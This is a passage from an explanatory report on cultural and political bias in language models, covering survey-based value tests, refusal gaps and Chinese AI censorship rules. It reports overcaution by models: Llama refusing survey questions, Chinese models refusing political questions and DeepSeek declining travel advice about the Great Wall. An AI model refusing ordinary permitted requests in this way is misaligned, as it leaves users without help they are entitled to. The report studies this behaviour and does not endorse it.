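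Concern for the user is another possible explanation. The flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia. A model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh and could be arrested for it. The models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. The Board worries that someone organising a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government would get less help, but it didn't test a request of that kind.

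The Board's other requests didn't show the same gap in refusals. The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion about both groups of places, and more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. Risk came up in the reasoning for 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for the permissive places.

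### Pressures to do better

Growth is the clearest commercial reason to close the gaps. Anthropic's *India brief economic index* reports that India accounts for 5.8% of use of Claude's consumer app, second only to the United States, but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per person. Anthropic describes this difference as a significant opportunity. Daepp and Slaughter think better language support probably played a large part in the recent growth of AI use in poorer countries.

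Local developers add competition. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 chats in Punjabi would cost about 24,700 rupees ($262) a month on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 5,600 rupees ($59) on Sarvam's largest model. Sarvam's lower price per token accounts for more of that difference than its tokeniser does. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the answers, so the cheaper chatbot may not be the better purchase.

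Governments want models that work in local languages because tax offices and public clinics have to serve people who speak no English. But the need is greatest in poorer countries, which have the least money to spend. The World Bank calls for deliberate investment in text and in local developers, which suggests it doesn't expect the market to close the gap alone.

Price cuts lower costs for everyone but leave the cost ratio between languages unchanged. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum, records an 80% price cut for the company's small GPT-5.6 Luna model in July 2026. If Luna uses the same tokeniser as GPT-5, a Punjabi exchange now costs about half as much as the same exchange in English did before the cut, but still 2.62 times as much as the English one does today.

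## Can survey questions show whose values a model reflects?

Survey questions can show that many language models favour similar values, but they can't reliably match a model's values to those of a particular country. In English-language tests, models from the United States, France and China have all favoured tolerance and self-expression over security and conformity. But a friendlier prompt or a reversed list of options can change a single model's answers substantially.

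### From ten answers to a point on a map

The World Values Survey has interviewed people around the world about religion, family and politics since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to draw a map of cultural differences between countries. Researchers now often ask a language model the same ten questions and see where its answers fall on that map.

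Eight of the questions ask how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two ask them to pick the most important of four national goals and up to five qualities that children should learn at home.

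Answers to such questions tend to be correlated. For example, someone who says God is very important may also be more likely to say abortion is never justifiable. A statistical method called principal component analysis uses these correlations to reduce the ten answers to two scores. One runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its people's scores, and researchers measure the straight-line distance between that position and the model's.

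In the influential early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the same map as 107 countries and territories. They prompted each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all but GPT-3, repeated the questions with nine similar descriptions. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The models' positions were close together on the self-expression scale but more spread out on the traditional–secular scale.

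The map's two scores capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can sit next to a country and still disagree with its people on several questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some survey questions are more about people's experience than their values. Questions about signing petitions or national pride, for example, suit a model badly because it has never signed a petition and has no nationality.

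A model can give answers close to those of Finns without understanding Finns. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Finland, its distance from real Finnish answers rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The same instruction for Jordan cut its distance from Jordanian answers from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o's default answers happened to resemble Finnish ones, but it imitated Jordanians much more accurately than Finns.

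### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how steady such positions are. They asked 12 models the ten questions and rebuilt the map from 88 countries with complete data. They used 30 versions of the instruction before each question: ten neutral, ten friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and ten blunt ("Be direct and give your candid response"). They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

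For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(*m*, *q*) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of answers is spread. The first covers repeated runs of one prompt, the second the 30 versions, and the third the average answers of the different models. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

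The French model Mistral 7B, for example, rated the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a spread of 2.26 across repeated runs and 3.74 across prompts, while the spread between models was 1.90. The first two spreads add up to 3.16 times the third, so Mistral's average answer to this question is almost useless for comparing it with other models.

Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the other 117, or 42%.

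| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression score | Secular score | Questions with more noise than signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
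| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT 7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 4 of 9 |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between real countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.11. (These units may not match the earlier study's, because Tao and colleagues built their map from individual people's answers and Nguyen and Ahmad from national averages.)

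The 42% depends partly on the formula. Adding the two kinds of noise gives the highest possible total. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That would lower GPT-4o mini's ratio for national pride from 1.18 to 0.86, so some of the 49 cases would pass. Mistral's ratio for God would still be 2.30. The researchers could not measure variation between repeated runs for Claude and counted it as zero, so Claude's true ratios may be higher.

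A model's ratio can also be low when its answers vary. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different score from its first one in 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so widely on that question. Steady answers can be strange, too. Qwen2.5 3B was among the steadiest of the 12 models, but its secular score was too high to fit on the researchers' chart.

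Refusals cause a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. The researchers had to leave both models off the map. Safety training makes models cautious about the subjects that best distinguish countries, so refusals may become more common in such tests.

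### Why the Western lean survives

All ten models with a position landed in the self-expression half of the map. If each had been equally likely to land in either half, all ten would land in that half about once in 1,000 tries. The models aren't independent, since three belong to one family and several probably learned from similar text, but random noise should still have pushed some of them the other way. On average, the friendly and blunt prompts moved models further towards self-expression.

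The ratio doesn't count against this lean, because its "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models shared the same Western values, that spread would be close to zero and the ratio would be very high. A high ratio means that the survey can't be used to tell one model from another, so it can't establish a model's precise position, but it can still show a direction that the models share.

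The models' shared lean is narrower than the word "Western" suggests, though. All ten lean towards self-expression, but they differ on religion and tradition. Their secular scores run from −1.72 to 3.96, with four below zero and six above.

The Chinese models make the cause harder to identify. Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes: English prompts, a skewed training corpus and the values of an American development team. American teams did not build Qwen or Yi, yet both models lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the lean has less to do with training text than with the survey, but this goes too far, because a model built in China may still have learned mostly from English text. The results do challenge the idea that a model takes on the values of its developer's country. Testing AceGPT could have shown whether Arabic training text moves a model towards Arab countries,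 but it refused too many questions.

The lean also appears in larger Chinese models and in Chinese-language tests. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked ten Chinese and ten American models whether 19 actions, such as divorce and casual sex, could be justified. Every model that answered all the questions gave answers closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly. The researchers suggest several possible causes besides English text, including training on the output of American models and standard methods for making models harmless.

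A second questionnaire in the same study, about moral principles, gave a similar result. It is less convincing because even the average Chinese respondent's answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used another kind of test and found a different result. Qwen closely matched published scores for Chinese culture, while DeepSeek differed from them on several measures.

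### The limits of an English questionnaire

Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, even when testing models made for Chinese or Arabic speakers. This avoids translation errors, but it could make every model look more Western than it does to a user in Shanghai or Riyadh. Nine of the 12 models are small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. But larger models don't necessarily give steadier answers, since GPT-4o failed on six questions while the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B failed on none.

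Translation alone doesn't seem to bring models much closer to local values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four newer models in seven languages. They measured the average distance between the models' answers and local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking in the local language changed that distance by between a decrease of 0.01 and an increase of 0.03. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models' political leanings shifted with the language of the prompt, but it detected no match between those shifts and the values of the language's speakers. It covered only 16 languages, so it could have missed a modest match.

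The form of the question matters more. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from a given country would answer, the average distance between its answers and the real ones fell from 0.34 to 0.27. But this kind of question tests what a model knows about a country, and a model can predict Egyptians' answers well yet answer differently when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt.

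### Reversed scales and missing neutral answers

Other changes to a questionnaire can alter the result as much as tone does. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than the typical spread between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. National averages are close together, so a modest shift can move a model's answers past the averages of several countries.

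Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent bias. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they forced the model to choose, but when they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The ranking therefore depended on the forced choice, though the model may still be biased and have learned that neutrality is the safe answer.

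They also tested whether agreement on one subject predicts agreement on others. They sorted 65 countries into groups using one or two of six cultural measures, then compared these groups with the ones they got from all six. The groups matched little better than chance, both for people's answers and for models' imitations of them. A model that agrees with Swedes about religion may therefore disagree with them about work.

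The way software picks a model's words also affects how closely its answers match people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the answers of Americans with those of a small Mistral model that was asked to reason before answering. When the software drew words at random according to their probabilities, the difference was 0.022, about as small as the differences among Western countries. When it always took the most likely word, the difference was 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

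Even the good match was partly misleading, because the model had roughly the right average answers without resembling a population of Americans. Among people, some opinions tend to go together, such as wanting a bigger role for religion and wanting mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický checked whether the model's answers were linked in the same way across repeated runs. The model's pattern of links differed more from the American pattern than the patterns of any two countries in the study differed from each other.

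### Asking for advice instead

Most people ask chatbots for help, not for answers to a survey. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of each of eight open models using two standard questionnaires, then ranked them again by how probable the model found various replies to real users' questions. Human raters had already linked those replies to particular values. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the two questionnaire rankings scored 0.74 against each other but only about 0.3 against the ranking based on replies.

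People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with. The researchers think models do worse partly because a questionnaire's wording makes it obvious which value each item measures. When they disguised the items, the models' answers became less consistent. The test of replies is also limited, because the models judged replies they had not written.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the April 2026 audit of individualism, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for open-ended advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, the user's family has chosen someone for them to marry, but the user feels no emotional connection. The audit collected 840 replies in seven languages. Only some of the prompts named the user's country. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).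 The 0.76-point gap between advice and local values is the average rating minus a score based on the World Values Survey.

The ratings may be unreliable. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores explain only about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges may also share the biases of the models they rated. The audit also gave them the user's country, so they could have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German.

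The survey scores look even weaker. For women's careers in India, the audit reports a score of 2.08 in its text and 1.00 in its table. It takes its divorce figures from question 45, but Haslett and colleagues, who use the same wave of the survey, list the divorce question as number 185. For the two marriage dilemmas, which produced some of the largest gaps, the audit may therefore be comparing advice with survey answers on another subject.

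Several countries also have a score of exactly 1 or 5, which the audit explains as the end of the survey's scale. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scores so that the most individualist country got a 5. This affects the audit's most surprising result, that models gave Japanese users advice 0.43 points more collectivist than Japanese values. Japan's score was 5 in four of the ten dilemmas, so even the most individualist advice could not have exceeded it.

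More seriously, nobody asked people in these countries what they would advise. A Nigerian who holds traditional views about marriage might still tell an unhappy friend to refuse a match. In many of the dilemmas, the user also states a clear wish, such as "I do not want to give up my career", which could draw sympathetic advice from anyone. The audit gives some evidence that the three models favour personal choice, but its figures for the gap in each country aren't reliable.

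### What surveys do well

Researchers keep using surveys because surveys avoid the audit's difficulties. Models and people answer the same questions with the same options, so nobody has to convert a page of advice into a number or find a matching human score. This let Tao and colleagues compare five models with 393,536 sets of human answers. Other researchers can repeat such a test on new models in a day, as Nguyen and Ahmad did. They confirmed the general lean but corrected the claim of precision.

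Better methods can also make the answers more consistent. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate what share of a population would choose each option. They cite earlier work in which rewording this kind of prompt barely changed the estimates, with correlations above 0.96. The four models placed most of 40 named countries close to their latest surveyed positions, though the estimates were usually several years out of date. This is good evidence that surveys can measure a model's knowledge of other people's values, but weaker evidence about the values in the model's own advice.

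### What a sound test would need

A sound survey would keep the original wording of the questions. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the question about God to avoid refusals, its median noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45. A sound survey would also vary the tone, the order of the options and the language, offer a neutral answer, and count refusals instead of dropping them. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plan before they start, so that they can't pick the version with the most striking result. Researchers should then show the whole area of the map in which a model's answers fall, because a single dot hides how much the answers vary.

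None of this is expensive. Asking ten questions with 30 prompts each, in five languages, and repeating everything ten times takes 15,000 requests. If each request uses 150 tokens for the question and 300 for the answer, including some reasoning, the survey costs about $200 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

Researchers would also need to test models on ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The task changed their choices significantly in 37% of comparisons. On matters of taste, all five favoured richer countries more than usual when they had no task, and most surveys question models without one. *Scenario-based Probing and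 Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to keep the link to human data by turning the map's questions into everyday scenarios and plotting the results on the same map.

A model's open-ended advice still needs to be compared with advice from people. Researchers could ask people in Nigeria, India and Japan to advise on the same dilemmas, then have others from those countries rate the human and machine advice without knowing which was which. This would cost far more than $200, but it would directly measure the gap between the two.

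## Can a failure be blamed on the country a model comes from?

A country's laws can explain some of its models' failures, but a model's nationality alone explains little. China requires AI services to keep political answers within official limits, and models from Chinese companies have refused far more questions about Chinese politics than American models have. But in a different test, a Chinese model was the worst of three at imitating Chinese people's answers about religion. The label "Chinese" or "American" also covers several things, each of which can affect a model's answers.

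### Six things "a Chinese model" can mean

The Japanese company Abeja builds models for factories and offices in Japan on top of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues asked an Abeja model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. One reply described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's official position.

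Whether this is a Chinese model depends on what the word describes:

- Developer origin. Abeja's model has two developers, because Alibaba trained the original and Abeja adapted it.
- The language of the training text. Takase and Honda's estimates suggest that Qwen 2.5's was mostly English.
- The source of the text. A page in Chinese may come from a novelist in Shanghai, a newspaper in Taipei or one of the government scripts that Waight and colleagues traced across the web.
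- The annotators. OpenAI is American, but more of InstructGPT's surveyed annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American.
- The law that applies to the developer or the service.
- The place and form of deployment. The same model can run on its developer's website, behind a filter, or on a factory's own computer with no filter at all.

The phrase "an American model" is just as vague, since an American company can train a model on British newspapers and Indian forums and sell it in Brazil.

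### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers put the same sensitive questions to models from two countries, in two languages, and record how often the models refuse. (The rates are invented.)

| Developer | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 42% | 26% | 16 points |
| American | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| Difference | 36 points | 24 points | 12 points |

The Chinese developers' models refuse more often than the American developers' models, by 36 points in Chinese and 24 in English, so the average effect of developer origin is 30 points. Asking in Chinese rather than English raises the refusal rate by 16 points for the Chinese developers' models and 4 for the American ones, an average of 10.

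The 12 points in the corner are the interaction, the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects. An American model asked in English refuses 2% of the time. Adding 24 points for a Chinese developer and 4 for a Chinese prompt gives 30%, but Chinese models asked in Chinese actually refuse 42% of the time. The interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. A Chinese prompt adds 16 points to the Chinese models' refusal rate and only 4 to the American models', but it triples the American rate while multiplying the Chinese rate by 1.6.

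Developer origin has the larger effect here, but the table doesn't show why. The Chinese companies may have trained on text from which censors had removed the subject, told annotators to reward refusals, or put a filter in front of the finished model. Any of these could produce the same 30-point effect. The cause of the language effect is also unclear. Chinese text on the subject may be scarce, the developers may have supplied more examples of refusals in Chinese, or a filter may recognise a dissident's name only in Chinese characters.

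More comparisons would help separate the causes. If the researchers ran the Chinese models on their own computers and the 42% fell to 20%, the online filter would account for 22 percentage points. Testing each model before and after post-training would show how much that stage added. But six causes that can each be Chinese or American make 64 combinations, and most of them don't exist. For example, it would be hard to find a model that a Chinese company had trained on only American text, where Chinese law didn't apply.

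### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of China's existing censorship, in which the government makes companies responsible for policing their own platforms. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Article 21 penalizes violations under existing cybersecurity and data laws.

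Technical standards set numerical requirements for these duties, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a test of four Chinese models by the think tank CEIAS. A company must submit 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. Refusing a sensitive question counts as acceptable. To discourage blanket refusals, the standards also limit wrongful refusals to 5% of the harmless questions. But companies probably write those questions themselves, so they can choose ones unrelated to politics. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

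The law can affect a model through its training text as well as its filters. The Measures require companies to use lawful training data and to retrain models that produce illegal content. In 2025 the regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using "questionable data sources". If a model can't answer questions about a protest because its developer left out text to comply with such a rule, both the law and the missing text caused the failure.

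### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and five American ones (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025 and the rest from 2023. The 145 questions covered events the Chinese government had censored on social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, changing the order each time, but couldn't complete all 100 for Ernie Bot.

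When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.2% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. Some refusals were on subjects that hardly seem political. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

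The results on accuracy are less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship, though they acknowledge that a model can also give false answers because its training data contains too little about a subject.

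They then considered other explanations for the refusals. If the Chinese training text were the whole cause, models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English, wherever they came from. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. (Ernie Bot answered only Chinese prompts.)

The Chinese models might also have been less capable, or built for customers who preferred caution. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less-sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that people in China can still look up on Baidu. The gap between the two groups of models was much smaller on these questions, which is good evidence against a general lack of ability.

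Missing training text could still explain some of the Chinese models' refusals on dissidents, because censors remove far more writing about dissidents than about regulations. The researchers' software also counted short answers containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so it could have recorded ignorance as refusal. The results from English prompts are stronger evidence against missing text, because English sources cover Chinese dissidents well, yet the Chinese models still refused more often than the American ones.

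ChatGLM allows a rough comparison of models from before and after the rules. The tested version came out before August 2023 and refused far less than the three later Chinese models, while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed over the same period. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference instead.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals. The rules are still the most likely explanation, because they restrict the subjects where the gap is widest. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from compliance with them during post-training and how much from decades of censored Chinese text.

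### Four companies under one law

In April 2026, the CEIAS experiment found large differences between models from different Chinese companies, which would have behaved alike if the law alone determined their answers. It tested four models with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, in English and Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then discussed the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often material about China substantially displaced material about the country in question, for the ten most sensitive topics.

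| Model | Developer | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 8% | 62% |

The language of the prompt had no apparent effect on Qwen but an effect of 54 points on GLM, so a result from one model may not hold for another. The four models were more alike on questions about Taiwan, where between 50% and 97.5% of each model's answers failed. Even a question about Taiwanese food could lead a model to state that Taiwan is part of China.

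These figures are approximate. Each question was asked only once per language, and another language model, Claude, scored the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, which may add their own instructions.

### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for political differences without asking models for their opinions. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person.

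The models' ratings of people varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt. Western companies' models rated people associated with equality and human rights relatively positively, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively negatively. Across all the models, Russian prompts led to more favourable ratings of people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union.

The most striking comparison is also the hardest to interpret, because the developer and the language change together. Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders much more favourably than American models prompted in English did. The American models preferred Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Comparing the 42% with the 2% in the invented table has the same problem.

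Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model was more positive about supporters of the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba wants to compete internationally, while Baidu concentrates on Chinese customers.

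Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the ratings rather than the writing. Two models could write the same paragraph about Snowden and differ in whether they rated it as positive.

The news site PsyPost covered the study under the headline *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). That wording suggests a cause, but Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify one, because companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

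### Before and after post-training

One way to look for the cause is to test the same model at two stages of its training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Each pair of countries appeared in both orders.

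Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear leaning for or against China. Afterwards, the average odds were about 18 to one in China's favour. During post-training, the three Western companies' models shifted against China, and all of the four Chinese companies' models except 01.AI's Yi shifted towards it. Six of the seven shifts matched the company's origin, which is suggestive, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight.

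Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China in the end. Turning against China is also different from favouring one's own country. The French company Mistral's model disfavoured France when prompted in English and favoured it only in French. (The English result is unreliable, because the model gave most of its probability to words that weren't valid answers.)

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Bladon and Bent treat Qwen's early neutrality as evidence against the influence of training text because they believe Alibaba trained the model mainly on Chinese. If most of the text was English, as Takase and Honda estimated, a neutral result is less surprising. When Qwen could explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference also weakened, and it picked China about as often as the other country.

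Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that their questions don't reveal. They also can't tell whether annotators, safety training or something else in post-training caused the shift, or whether any company intended it.

### Do models fit their home populations best?

Chinese and French models fell in the same half of the cultural map as American ones, but that test measured the models' default answers. It did not show whether a model portrays people from its developer's country more accurately than foreigners. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to imitate particular groups of people.

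Researchers gave Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3 one question from the World Values Survey, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The survey data had no Polish respondents, so they used Slovakia as a proxy for Poland.

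The researchers measured how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the spread of real answers, then divided by the nine steps on the scale. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, the distance would be 3/9, or 0.33. Lower figures mean a better match.

| Model | Developer's country | American personas | Slovak personas | Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
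| Gemma 3 12B | United States | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Bielik 11B | Poland | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B | China | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

Each of the three models matched another population better than its home population. Bielik was the closest of the three to every population, and Qwen was furthest from the Chinese one. Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8 even when imitating Chinese people, although 52% of the Chinese respondents had answered 1.

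Comparing one country with another is less reliable. Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that Chinese answers cluster at the bottom of the scale, which makes them easier to match than the widely spread American ones. Gemma's results also appear to contain an error. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1, which is six steps away. Those respondents alone would bring the distance to about 0.35, well above the reported 0.199.

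Qwen was also about a third the size of the other two models, which may explain why it was worse at imitation. Because the study used only one question, it can show that a model's home population isn't always its best match, but not that developer origin never matters.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then tried to correct the worst mismatches. They trained Bielik on the most common answers of the five American groups it had imitated worst, using 1,180 examples, none of them about religion. On the question about God, the distance for those groups fell by an average of 16.8%. It fell by 10.4% for Slovak personas but rose by 50.2% for Chinese ones. Bielik's five worst matches, previously all American, were now all Chinese people aged 50 or over.

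The same treatment failed with Qwen. After training on answers from five Chinese groups, Qwen matched four of them less well than before and matched Americans better.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moved the bias from one culture to another. A simpler explanation is that it made the models give higher numbers for everyone, in which case neither model learned much about the groups in its training examples. Bielik's answers rose after training on data from Americans, and Qwen's answers rose for the Chinese group that the researchers plotted, even though its training data came from Chinese people.

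### Shared text, copied answers and borrowed models

National labels are also unreliable because developers in different countries use the same materials. Companies around the world can train on Common Crawl's web pages, for example, which may be one reason models don't always group by country. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan found in *Hawkish AI?* that, across more than 400 invented international crises, DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta, as well as Alibaba's Qwen2. DeepSeek and the two American models it resembled were all more hawkish than GPT-4o.

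A developer can also train a model on a foreign model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model may pick up the older one's habits along with its skills. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Mahmood's written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't prove that they did so.

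*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that DeepSeek's model was apparently built with stolen American technology and that it censors information as Chinese law requires. If both allegations are true, an odd answer from DeepSeek could have originated in either country.

Companies can retrain open models from other countries. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese political censorship and published the result as *R1 1776*. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. Perplexity describes the new model as unbiased, but it hasn't disclosed exactly where the replacement answers came from, so outsiders can't check whether the retraining replaced one government's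 view with another's.

Adapting a model doesn't always remove its earlier behaviour. Colville and colleagues found official Chinese positions in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek, as well as in Abeja's. Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Their licences don't usually require a company to name the model it started from, so a user may not know that a Japanese or German product is based on a Chinese model.

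The company that hosts a model can also change its answers. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking with the version on Moonshot's international website, which can search the web. The downloadable model kept close to official positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The website gave more balanced answers to some of the same questions, using sources such as Human Rights Watch. On other questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan, the website began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. These refusals are consistent with a filter for "illegal and harmful information" that Moonshot had registered with the Chinese regulator. Website users would therefore see both more criticism of China and more obvious censorship than people who downloaded the model.

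### The US government's evaluations

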